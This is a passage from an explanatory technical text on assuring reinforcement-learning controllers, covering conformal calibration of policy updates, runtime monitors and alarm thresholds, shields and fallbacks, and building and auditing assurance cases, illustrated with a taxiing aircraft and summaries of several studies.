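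The 2025 paper by the same group uses the same update for the circle around the pedestrian. With 1,000 runs per round, the radius shrank from a deliberately large value to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at or above 90 per cent. When the radius was recalibrated each round without an allowance, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had settled. In a second test, with five other quadcopters, the radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, and every method avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned among similarly careful neighbours and barely reacted to the changes. The allowance therefore matters most where the surroundings respond strongly to the controller, which is also where κ is hardest to justify.

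### Capping the change

The size of an update can also be the thing that one calibrates. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with an old policy of acceptable risk and a new one that performs better but hasn't been tested. They use a mixture of the two,

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π_new(a | x), β · π_old(a | x) )

where x is the situation. A very small β gives the old policy and a very large one gives the new policy.

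Suppose the old policy taxis slowly with probability 0.9 and fast with probability 0.1, and the new one does so with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 0.5, the two minimums are 0.2 for slow and 0.05 for fast, which scale to 0.8 and 0.2. If slow runs break a limit 1 per cent of the time and fast runs 20 per cent, the risk is 2.9 per cent for the old policy, 4.8 per cent for the mixture and 16.2 per cent for the new policy. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the engineer could use this mixture but could not move much closer to the new policy.

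In practice the engineer doesn't know the risks of slow and fast runs and has to estimate them from the old policy's data with importance weights. Picking the boldest mixture that seems safe would favour estimates that happen to be too low. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with the smallest β, increase it step by step, and stop before the estimated risk first exceeds the tolerance. The estimate includes an imaginary extra case with the worst possible loss. They prove that the average loss is at most

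α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where α is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen β would change if one calibration case were different. The proof needs no limits on the physics. It does need overlap, known action probabilities, an old policy whose risk really is within the tolerance, and situations that keep coming from the same distribution. It also uses exact weights that take too long to compute, so the experiments rely on approximations.

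One experiment let software choose which records to add to its training data, with a 20 per cent tolerance for forbidden choices. The method kept to that tolerance on all three datasets while the prediction error fell. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols as a stand-in for designing molecules. Without a cap on rule-breaking proposals, more than 80 per cent soon broke the rules, while the cap held the share near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances somewhat above 60 per cent gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because fewer proposals were wasted. All these tolerances are far looser than one failure in a thousand runs.

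The method is also difficult to transfer to a taxi run because a run involves 1,800 linked choices. In these experiments each case involves one choice, and the software can discard a proposal before anyone acts on it. Conformal methods that learn a policy from independent cases, such as patients who each receive one treatment, also need only one probability ratio per case, and one patient's treatment doesn't change the next patient. If the ratio for a whole taxi run may not exceed 5, the average ratio per step may not exceed 1.0009, so the new policy can barely differ from the old one. The software also can't reject a run in advance, because later commands depend on gusts that haven't happened yet.

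### Retest, reweight or take a smaller step

In simulation, the engineer should nearly always retest when the policy changes. Three thousand runs of three minutes each take an hour and a half on a hundred processors, which is too little time to justify relying on the assumptions of a reweighting scheme. The engineer can reuse the old starting conditions if nobody has used them to tune the new policy.

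Evidence from real runs is harder to reuse. Pairs of real and simulated runs collected under the old policy show how accurate the simulator is over the speeds, positions and commands that policy covered. The engineer should first check whether the new policy stays within that range. If it does, the pairs are still evidence of the simulator's accuracy, although they don't count as runs of the new policy. If it doesn't, the engineer needs to collect new pairs where the new policy goes outside the range.

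Reweighting real runs makes sense if the logging policy varied its commands at random, the engineer stored the probabilities, and each run has at most a few dozen decisions. A policy that chooses one of three speeds at each of five junctions could qualify, but one that steers ten times a second would exceed the decision limit within seconds. Before any estimate is made, the average weight should be close to 1, because a much lower average means that runs typical of the new policy are missing from the log. The effective sample size should also be at least as large as the number of runs that a direct test would need. A direct test for 99.9 per cent success needs 3,000 runs, and few teams have that many real runs even before weighting.

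Limiting the size of an update is the right choice when the first real runs of a new policy are dangerous. The team might raise the taxi speed from 5 to 5.5 m per second, collect runs and recalibrate the margins before raising it again. The margin should include an allowance for each step if someone can defend the value of κ with measurements. Otherwise, small steps are still sensible, but the claim for each new policy has to be based on runs of that policy.

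## Monitoring the controller in operation

Tests before approval cover only the conditions that the engineers thought of. In service, the taxiing aircraft may meet standing water, a faulty sensor or an oddly shaped vehicle, and the frozen policy will still output a steering command. A runtime monitor runs alongside it and signals when the policy's output should not be relied on. The correct command isn't known during operation, so the monitor has to judge reliability from some other measurement.

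### Four signals

The simplest monitor measures how far the current input lies from the inputs recorded on ordinary runs. The engineer computes this distance on a separate set of ordinary runs and sets the threshold at a high percentile, often the 95th or 99th. This monitor can miss a serious fault when each input looks ordinary on its own. For example, a position reading that arrives half a second late is still a normal position for a taxiing aircraft.

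The engineer can also monitor disagreement within an ensemble, whose members may predict values, actions or the next state, and can set the threshold from clean runs in the same way. Disagreement does not reveal errors that all the members share. For example, ten policies trained in a simulator that gives the tyres too much grip may all take a bend too fast.

A monitor can also measure surprise, the difference between the aircraft's next state and the state that a model of the aircraft predicted from the current state and the command. The threshold again comes from clean runs. The observed state serves as a reference value, available a tenth of a second after the prediction, much as the runway's dimensions did in the landing system's consistency check. But the comparison tests the model of the aircraft, not the policy. If a policy steers smoothly off a dry runway, the monitor measures no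 surprise, because the aircraft responds as the model predicts.

A predicted breach of the written requirement is the monitoring signal closest to an assurance claim. The monitor forecasts the next few seconds and warns if the worst plausible margin against the requirement falls below zero. The requirement fixes this threshold, so the engineer needs data only to set the width of the forecast's error band. The monitor misses breaches beyond its forecast horizon and breaches that its model fails to predict.

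*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, using ten frozen policies per task. The main disturbances were sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a disturbed moment scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column covers delayed observations in a lunar lander task.

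| Signal | AUROC, main disturbances | Average delay of alarm (steps) | AUROC, delayed observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar states | 0.83 | 53 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble disagreement about the next state | 0.86 | 27 | 0.52 |
| Error of the predicted next state | 0.91 | 12 | 0.69 |
| Mittag and colleagues' detector | 0.96 | 11 | 0.68 |

The detector averages the surprise over 20 steps and compares the average with the usual level at that point in the run. It also compares forward with backward predictions, the paper's original idea, but a version without the backward model did about as well and raised the alarm two steps sooner. The paper recommends that simpler version.

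The delays are less impressive than they look, because the thresholds allowed alarms on 5 per cent of clean steps. A random alarm with the same rate would first go off after only 20 steps on average.

Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of testing monitors, which is to compare scores before and after a fault. Scores tend to drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so drift can look like a response to the fault. When they marked an imaginary fault on clean runs, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find it. Comparing each disturbed run with a clean run from the same start, at the same time step, avoids this problem.

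### Unusual, unsure and dangerous

Distance, disagreement and surprise don't measure danger. An unusual input, an uncertain policy and a high likelihood of harm can each occur without the other two.

Suppose that, on the approach to the parked maintenance vehicle, five of ten separately trained policies command a full left turn and the other five a full right. The disagreement is about as large as it can be, but both turns are safe, so harm is unlikely as long as the software picks one policy and stays with it. Repainted runway markings make the camera picture unusual, but the policy may steer as well as ever. On the bend where all ten policies go too fast, harm is likely even though the input is familiar and the policies agree.

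Using variance to measure disagreement makes the parked vehicle look even worse. With left and right coded as −1 and +1, the even split has a variance of 1, while commands scattered evenly over the whole range have a variance of only 1/3, even though scattered commands are the better sign of confusion. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses entropy, which depends on how many different commands occur and not on how far apart they are. With the range divided into 20 bins, the even split has an entropy of 1 bit and the scattered commands have 4.3 bits. The robots in that paper learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the problem is the same.

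In a 2023 workshop paper, *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues studied such splits on a 10-by-10 grid. Their agents, trained among known obstacles, could move up, down, left or right. When the goal lies on a diagonal from the agent, two moves are equally good, so the ensemble splits between them even though neither is dangerous.

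An average of "up" and "right" means nothing on a grid, so the method counts the agents' votes for each move and takes the variance of the four counts. With ten agents, a unanimous vote gives 18.75, a 5–5 split gives 6.25, and votes of 3, 3, 2 and 2 give 0.25, so a low variance means high uncertainty. To remove the harmless splits, the method repeats the vote with a known obstacle in place of the unknown one, then subtracts the unknown-obstacle variance from the known-obstacle variance. If the vote is 5–5 both times, the difference is zero and there is no alarm. If it goes from 5–5 with the known obstacle to 3, 3, 2 and 2 with the unknown one, the difference is 6.

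They then tried every position of the agent and the unknown obstacle. Without a monitor, the average probability of hitting the obstacle was 4.2 per cent. The plain vote count reduced the probability of a hit without a warning to 0.39 per cent, and the subtraction reduced it to 0.25 per cent, with about 11 per cent false alarms either way. (The text of the paper gives improvements by factors of about 20 and 1.75, but its table implies 17 and 1.6.)

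The subtraction requires knowing which object is unfamiliar and where it is, and a system with that information would hardly need the monitor. Eilers and colleagues also assumed that the agent would always find a safe way around the object after an alarm. Still, the study clearly shows why raw disagreement is a poor measure of danger when a task has several good solutions.

*Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, from the same workshop, examined unfamiliar inputs. A vehicle with a camera drove through a simulated warehouse. A path planner and a conventional controller proposed its speed and turning rate, and a learned policy changed them to avoid obstacles. The training obstacles were blue or dark red, and the test obstacles were green and had different shapes.

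The monitor was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It was trained on 20,000 pictures of the familiar warehouse, so it reconstructed familiar obstacles well but blurred green ones. The uncertainty score was based on how probable the picture was under this model.

In about 70 runs among the green obstacles, some crashes had high uncertainty scores, while very few runs without a crash did. Other crashes had low scores, perhaps because the vehicle hit a wall or the policy was badly trained, but the study did not separate these causes. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues scored only the last picture of each run, so the results don't show whether a warning would have come in time. They also had no fallback to test. The autoencoder failed to reproduce the floor's texture, which would matter if the danger were a patch of oil.

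### How much harm detection prevents

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured what both workshop papers had left open. Their policy controlled a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a goal, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 familiar runs. They then froze the policy and ran it 100 times with each of five changes. They counted a run as harmful if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 cm onto the table.

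The fallback was to stop moving the arm. Each harmful run was repeated from the same starting conditions, with the fallback activated earlier and earlier until the box no longer fell. This showed how many drops were preventable and how much warning time each one needed. The last column of the table is for a detector that uses the error in the predicted next state.

| Change | Successful runs | Harmful runs | Preventable | Average warning needed (steps) | Detected in time |
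|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 13 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 19 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16 | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 75% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20 | 29% |

Their three detectors scored well and almost equally on the usual measure, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 for telling changed environments from the original. But on average they caught only 52, 55 and 65 per cent of the preventable drops in time, and their false-positive rates were between 81 and 85 per cent. In the most striking case, the moving box, the detector in the table had an AUROC of 0.98 but gave a timely warning for fewer than a third of the preventable drops.

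One reason is that the policy coped with many of the changes. It delivered the heavy box in 82 of 100 runs, so an alarm for every heavy box would mostly have interrupted successful runs. Haider and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs is sensitive but not very specific, which seems fair. The fallback matters too. Stopping the arm could not have prevented 41 of the 68 drops of the moving box, but a better fallback might have prevented them with the same detector.

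### Thresholds for a whole run

Another reason for the many false alarms is arithmetic. Haider and colleagues set their thresholds so that 1 per cent of ordinary steps would exceed them. If the steps were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run of 500 steps would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

so about 99 per cent of harmless runs would set off an alarm. A three-minute taxi run with 1,800 steps would have 18 false alarms on average. To limit false alarms to 1 per cent of the 500-step runs, the rate per step would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

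Real scores change slowly, so false alarms cluster and fewer runs contain one than if the scores at each step were independent. If the score in effect changed only every 50 steps, a 500-step run would have ten chances of a false alarm, and about 10 per cent of runs would contain one. An engineer rarely knows how strongly successive scores depend on each other.

As with the camera network's errors, it's better to treat the whole run as one case. Suppose the highest score is recorded from each of 99 successful runs, and the threshold is the 95th smallest of these. The next successful run then has at most a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, provided that the runs are exchangeable. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies with time, because a score that is normal at one moment may be alarming at another. This method still limits false alarms per run.

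Such a guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, because all the calibration runs are successful. Results from Römer and colleagues show the trade-off between the two for a monitor that raises an alarm only if the input is unfamiliar and the entropy of the actions is high. With a separate threshold for each step, it detected 91 per cent of failures, on average 30 per cent of the way through the time allowed, but only 65 per cent of successful runs passed without an alarm. With one threshold for the whole run, set from the run maxima, 87 per cent of successful runs passed, but the monitor detected only 59 per cent of failures, and did so later, 45 per cent of the way through. When either signal alone could raise an alarm, the monitor detected 93 per cent of failures with the per-run threshold, but only 43 per cent of successful runs passed.

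They also warn against adding up a monitor's score over the whole run. Failed runs tend to last longer, so their totals are higher, and a monitor can seem to predict failure when it has mostly measured how long the run lasted.

The betting method from testing offers another way to limit false alarms per run. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply it to a learned function B of the state. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and should not rise on average from one step to the next. If all this holds, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting value of B. The monitor starts with 1 unit and bets that B will rise, multiplying its money at each step by

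1 + λ × (change in B)

where λ is at most 1/B, so that the money never becomes negative. As in testing, an alarm level of 20 units limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, here for each run.

An alarm here means that the safety certificate no longer fits the data, and Cao and colleagues stress that it doesn't predict harm. The formula shows that the aircraft can also leave the safe region without an alarm. If B climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1, the edge of the region, the money grows to at most 10 units, which is too little to trigger one. This is statistically correct, since a certificate that starts at 0.1 already allows a 10 per cent chance of leaving, but the pilot gets no warning.

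The 5 per cent limit on false alarms also applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs below 5 per cent, the engineer could divide that 5 per cent equally among the runs, but this raises the alarm level from 20 units to 20,000 and makes the monitor much less sensitive. Cao and colleagues can also raise the level early in a run to avoid reacting to brief disturbances, or lower it to get earlier warnings, though lowering it weakens the false-alarm guarantee.

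### A shield for an F-16's throttle

A shield is a monitor that can change the policy's action. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested one that combines a temporal-logic requirement with conformal prediction. Their policy, trained with PPO, set the throttle of a simulated F-16 ten times a second for 60 seconds. The simulation was heavily simplified, with the aircraft fixed in straight and level flight and only its airspeed and engine power able to change. The basic requirement was for airspeed to stay within 5 per cent of the commanded value for the last 10 seconds.

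At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. A linear formula predicts the next airspeed from the current airspeed, engine power and throttle.
2. The shield puts a band around the prediction. Its half-width is the 70th percentile of the errors on runs of the policy under normal conditions.
3. It repeats the prediction over six steps, or 0.6 seconds, and computes the worst margin to the requirement within the band.
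4. If some throttle setting within reach keeps this margin positive, the shield applies the most permissive such setting. If none does, it applies the one with the best margin.

Beirami and Islam compared this with the policy alone and with a simple shield that only limited how fast the throttle could change. They made 20 runs in each of four scenarios, tightening the requirement as the disturbances grew. The strongest scenario had a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, noisy and delayed signals, and a jump in the commanded speed.

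| Disturbance | Allowed error and period | Policy alone | With rate limit | With conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5%, last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 4%, last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3%, last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2%, last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the strongest scenario, the conformal shield met the requirement in 19 of 20 runs, the rate limit in 15 and the policy alone in 12. The shield's improvement over the policy alone is probably real, but its lead over the rate limit could easily be chance. With one failure in 20 runs, the shield's true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent. The comparison lacks a shield with the same predictor and no conformal band, which would show how much the band contributes. With the conformal shield, the aircraft also took longer to settle after a change of commanded speed, at 6.3 seconds against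 2.3 for the policy alone.

The paper describes the results as a "strong probabilistic safety guarantee under distribution shift", but the mathematics guarantees only that the band contains the next airspeed at least 70 per cent of the time, in conditions like those of the calibration runs. The allowed miss rate of 30 per cent per step adds up to 180 per cent over the six-step look-ahead, so there is no guarantee for the look-ahead or the whole run. Conditions also differ from calibration under the strong disturbances and under the shielded policy, which chooses other throttle settings. One can widen the band to account for the shift if its size has a known limit, but the paper gives none. The 95 per cent figure is therefore an observation from 20 runs.

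### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if it comes early enough for the response to work. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 8 m per second when a fault turns it 3 degrees away from the centreline. If it brakes at 1.5 m per second squared, it travels another 21 m before stopping and moves 1.1 m further sideways. A monitor that takes 11 steps of a tenth of a second to react adds almost 0.5 m of sideways movement. If the aircraft is more than about 0.4 m from the centreline when the fault starts, it will therefore cross the 2 m limit even though the monitor and the brakes both work. Handing over to a pilot who needs one more second uses up that 0.4 m.

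Instead of a human, a backup controller can take over completely, or a shield can override individual actions. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses a backup controller for an electricity network.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* also sets its threshold from the dangerous states, which is unusual. The engineers find held-out states in which the learned policy does worse over the long run than a reference policy, then choose the threshold so that only a small, stated share of these critical states falls below it. With 200 critical states and a 5 per cent allowance, the backup would take over in 190 of them. This directly limits missed dangers, but not the number of harmless states in which the backup also takes over, and it requires a trustworthy reference policy.

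The backup can also supply a guarantee that the learned policy lacks. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) switches between a learned policy and a backup according to the critic's value estimate. Under the paper's assumptions, the combination inherits the backup's guarantee of reaching the goal. Someone still has to show that the backup has this guarantee on the real aircraft.

Many fallbacks lack such a guarantee. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) describes a filter for frozen cruise-control policies. Its emergency fallback can leave the safety constraint violated if no available action satisfies it. The fallback acted on only 1.4 per cent of steps, but 31 of the 180 runs were still unsafe.

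### Testing the controller, monitor and fallback together

A fallback changes which states the aircraft visits, and so changes the data the monitor's threshold depends on. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured this effect on robot policies that follow written instructions. The threshold's nominal exceedance rate was 10 per cent, but the actual rate was 15.6 per cent on ordinary runs and 33.3 per cent when the controller used the monitor's output to decide when to replan. The paper therefore claims the nominal rate only for a monitor whose output does not affect the controller. A policy with a fallback is in effect a new policy, so this is the policy-induced shift that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tried to bound.

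Returning control to the policy also needs testing. After an emergency stop, the aircraft may be stationary, 1.5 m from the centreline and at an odd angle. If the policy never trained from such a position, it may trigger another alarm as soon as it takes over, and the aircraft may keep stopping and starting.

A fallback can make the system less safe. Suppose the policy alone fails in 10 of 10,000 runs. The monitor catches 8 of these failures in time, but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other runs, or about 500. If 1 per cent of these unnecessary stops cause an accident, for example because another aircraft is close behind, the total is 7 failures, of which 5 are new and 2 are ones the monitor missed. If 2 per cent cause an accident, the total is 12, which is 2 more than without the monitor.

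To measure the fallback's effect in a simulator, the engineer can run the policy alone and the complete system from the same starting conditions with the same disturbances, then count the runs that failed only without the fallback and those that failed only with it. The final test has to use the complete system, and the engineer has to restart it after any change to the policy, the threshold or the fallback.

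The written requirement may need changing too. It requires 99.9 per cent of runs to reach the holding point within 180 seconds, so a false alarm that ends in a stop is a failed run. A monitor that raises false alarms in 5 per cent of runs could not meet it. The engineer can lower the false-alarm rate to well below one run in a thousand or write separate requirements for staying on the runway and for finishing on time.

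## Writing the assurance case and judging one

By this stage the engineer has a frozen policy, a written requirement, several thousand simulated runs, a few hundred real ones and a monitor with a fallback. In the assurance case, the engineer has to use all of these to support the claim that the aircraft can taxi safely, and a reviewer has to find where the argument is weak.

### An early argument, for a system that keeps learning

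Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, sketched the top of such an argument. They drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with boxes for claims, for the reasoning that links them, and for the context in which they hold. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. It comes with definitions of "acceptably safe", of the system and of its environment. Four narrower claims support it:

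1. The system is in a safe configuration.
2. It can change its behaviour in response to rewards without creating a new hazard.
3. If it can't do that, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
4. The fail-safe state is safe.

Bragg and Habli assumed that learning continues in service, which makes the second claim very hard to support, because someone would have to show that none of the system's future changes will be dangerous without knowing what those changes are. One could restrict what the system may learn, but they pointed out that this might also prevent it from discovering the safest behaviour. They also raised the possibility of a system that updates its own safety argument as it learns, an idea they called "highly contentious".

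If the policy is frozen, the second claim matters only when the team retrains it, and the team can then test the new version before anyone uses it. The other three claims still apply, and the last two apply to the fallback. Bragg and Habli left the supporting evidence for later work and didn't give a numerical threshold for "acceptably safe". Their diagram is a good outline, but a reviewer couldn't use it to reject a policy.

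### The argument for a taxiing policy

A claim that a reviewer can reject has to be more specific. For the taxiing aircraft it might be:

*On the listed taxi routes, in daylight and with winds up to 15 knots, at least 99.9 per cent of runs meet the written requirement when this version of the policy steers, with its monitor and fallback.*

Several narrower claims have to hold for this one to be true.

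| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A run that meets the requirement is a safe run | Hazard analysis, pilots' verdicts on sample runs | A dangerous run that passes |
| The assumed conditions match the airport's | Records of wind, surface and traffic | A dangerous condition that is more common than assumed |
| The complete system meets the requirement in at least 99.9% of simulated runs | About 6,300 runs with at most two failures | Runs that depend on each other, or scenarios that the developers tuned the policy to |
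| The simulator reproduces whatever causes failures | Paired real and simulated runs, physical measurements | A failure that happens only on a real runway |
| The aircraft stops safely after an alarm | Runs with and without the fallback | Late alarms, or stops that cause accidents |
| The aircraft carries the software that the team tested | Version records, comparison of outputs | A difference between the test computer and the one on board |

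The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as a product of the development process together with a statement of fact that someone can verify. A folder of 6,300 run records therefore becomes evidence only when the team adds a statement, such as that two of the runs failed, which a reviewer can check by applying the requirement to the records again.

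The last row of the table is easy to overlook. Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small computer in the aircraft, which can change its outputs slightly. This makes the camera network's errors slightly different, but a steering policy acts on the result of its own earlier commands, so a small difference can grow during a run. It is safest to run the final tests with the converted version.

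The number of tests gives a confidence level only for the third claim, and the reviewer has to judge most of the others. Suppose the simulated runs give 95 per cent confidence in the 99.9 per cent figure, and the reviewer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the simulator is good enough. The combined confidence is then at least 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent. A million more simulated runs would raise that lower bound to at most 90 per cent. The reviewer's 90 per cent is also a personal judgement, which no number of runs can calibrate.

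#### A wrong requirement

The requirement for the taxiing policy applies only until the aircraft reaches the holding point. This is a serious gap, because an aircraft that arrives on time and then rolls across the holding line, perhaps onto a runway in use, would still meet the requirement.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a US Army-funded project, describe a hazard analysis that could find such gaps. For each command, the engineer asks whether the controller could create a hazard by failing to give it, giving it in the wrong context, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon. Asking this about the brake on the approach to the holding point reveals the gap. Because a learned policy goes straight from sensor readings to commands, it has no separate parts to analyse. The engineer therefore first divides the task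 into subtasks by hand, and the analysis leaves out any subtask that nobody thinks of.

#### A wrong operating distribution

Senczyszyn and colleagues also tested a drone's navigation policy under changed conditions. The policy kept the required separation in 100 per cent of baseline runs, 90 per cent of runs with a new type of obstacle and 55 per cent of runs in heavy wind. As with wet runways, the overall success rate depends on how often each condition occurs, so more runs in mostly calm weather would not show how much worse the policy might do at a windier site.

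Adding wind to the training raised success in heavy wind to 95 per cent. But retraining produced a new policy, which needs fresh tests in calm air and with the new obstacle too.

An assurance case can deal with some of this doubt by limiting the conditions in which the aircraft operates. The 15-knot wind limit only helps if somebody measures the wind before each run and has the authority to cancel the run. An assurance case can also limit what the system can do. The agent in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* receives live traffic data during a trial but doesn't communicate directly with pilots. A claim about such a trial needs less support than a claim about an agent whose instructions take effect immediately.

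#### A wrong simulator

In the test plan for the taxiing policy, 300 real runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the real failure rate. The stronger claim of 0.1 per cent depends on the simulator. The engineer can support that claim with measurements of tyre grip, steering delay and sensor noise, and with a list of the effects that the simulator leaves out and why each one is harmless.

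EASA sensibly holds that an AI-based tool used by an aviation organisation should be qualified to a level that matches the risk if people rely on its output in safety-related work without independently verifying it. The same principle suits a simulator, AI-based or not, when most of the evidence for a controller comes from it.

### From datasets to plans

In the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a team builds an assurance case in six stages during development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a standard argument pattern with the evidence it has collected. If a requirement does not hold, the team returns to an earlier stage. Imrie and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL.

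| Stage | AMLAS, for supervised learning | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the component, derived from the system's hazards | No change |
| 2. Requirements | Limits on the model's outputs, such as rates of missed and false detections | Limits on whole runs, which overlap with the system's own requirements |
| 3. Data | Datasets for training and verification | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
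| 4. Learning | A trained model, a log of design choices and internal test results | The same, with the reward function and any cost function in the log |
| 5. Verification | Checks against the requirements | The same checks, following the verification plan and looking for reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous outputs | The same, but the log has to record sequences of states |

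The third stage changes most. A supervised team can collect its pictures before training, and a reviewer can inspect them. A reinforcement learning policy produces its data as it learns, so before training there is no finished dataset to inspect, and the team can only decide how it will produce the data.

The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how runs start and end, and how the team will follow the policy's progress. The internal test plan describes how the developers will test their own policies. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while building the system.

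In AMLAS, datasets are judged by their relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Imrie and colleagues apply the same four properties to the simulator and the training plan. Relevance means that the simulated sensor inputs match the real ones, and accuracy means that the vehicle moves in the simulator as it would in the real world. Balance depends on how well the agent explores during training and whether it returns to states often enough. Completeness means that the simulator covers the operating environment.

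The division into stages works least well for balance. The team designs the reward function in stage 4, but the reward influences which states the policy visits, so changing it can upset the balance that the team argued for in stage 3. Imrie and colleagues recognise this overlap and leave it for future work. Until that work is done, a team that changes the reward should recheck the stage 3 argument.

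Even with a secret verification plan, the scenarios are no longer new to the developers once a policy has failed verification and they have learned why. The second attempt therefore needs fresh scenarios, for the same reason that a failed test resets the count of clean runs.

### Auditing the delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which could damage its cargo. The policy receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step. There are three requirements:

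- It reaches the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The developers tested the trained policy 1,000 times. The verification team then ran it from 500 random starts and from 250 starts between 0.2 and 0.3 m from the obstacle. It also did a model-checking calculation based on another 5,000 runs. The fourth column below shows the posterior probability that the true success rate is at least 60 per cent, calculated using the Beta formula with a uniform prior from the section on testing.

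| Test | Runs | Reached the goal | Probability that the requirement holds | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, random starts | 1,000 | 60.2% | 55% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 64% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 22% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% | – | 17.52 | 5.8% |

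#### Reaching the goal

The developers took a success rate of 60.2 per cent as a sign that the policy met its requirement, and passed it on. But the probability that it met the requirement was only 55 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence, they would have needed 626 successes in 1,000 runs. Pooling all 1,500 runs from random starts raises the probability only to 62 per cent.

More testing is impractical here, and the team would do better to improve the policy. If the true rate is 60.4 per cent, the team would need about 40,000 runs to have an even chance of reaching 95 per cent confidence. A policy with a true rate of 65 per cent would need only about 260.

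In the developers' test, about 32 per cent of runs ended with neither a collision nor success, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Yet the successful runs finished with 161 units left on average, which means they took only about 89 steps. A slightly larger battery therefore probably would not have helped many of the failed runs. A reviewer should watch a few of them to see whether some vehicles were circling or stuck.

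The 57.6 per cent from the difficult starts is weak evidence of a failure, though Imrie and colleagues treat it as one. A policy with a true rate of exactly 60 per cent would do this badly or worse in about 24 per cent of such tests. The gap between the difficult and the random starts is 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.8, so the test doesn't establish that the goal is harder to reach from the difficult starts. The requirement also applies to missions in general, so a policy could fall short from a rare type of start and still meet it. The teams reached both the pass at 60.2 per cent and the failure at 57.6 per cent by comparing an estimate with a limit and ignoring the estimate's uncertainty.

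The collision requirement has much better support. For random starts, either team's result alone gives a probability of more than 99 per cent that the collision rate is below 10 per cent. For the starts near the obstacle, the probability is about 88 per cent.

#### Time in unsafe zones

The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but both teams checked it with an average. An average of 15.94 steps could mean that no mission exceeded the limit, or that three quarters of them did, if those missions spent 21 steps in unsafe zones and the others almost none. Counting the missions that exceeded the limit would have checked it directly, and the team already had the data, since its training and test plans record the time in unsafe zones.

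An average above the limit is more informative. Missions that started near the obstacle averaged 23.48 steps, so some of them must have exceeded the 20-step limit.

Another problem is that the requirement allows no exceptions, and no finite number of clean runs can show that there will be none. A version such as "at most 1 per cent of missions exceed 20 steps" would be testable.

#### The model check

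The verification team built a simplified model of the vehicle as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. A state consists of the vehicle's status (travelling inside or outside an unsafe zone, collided, or arrived), its remaining energy, and its distances from the obstacle and from the unsafe zones. The team estimated the transition probabilities from 5,000 runs. They then used a program named PRISM to calculate the probability of reaching the goal with energy left, the probability of a collision and the expected time in unsafe zones.

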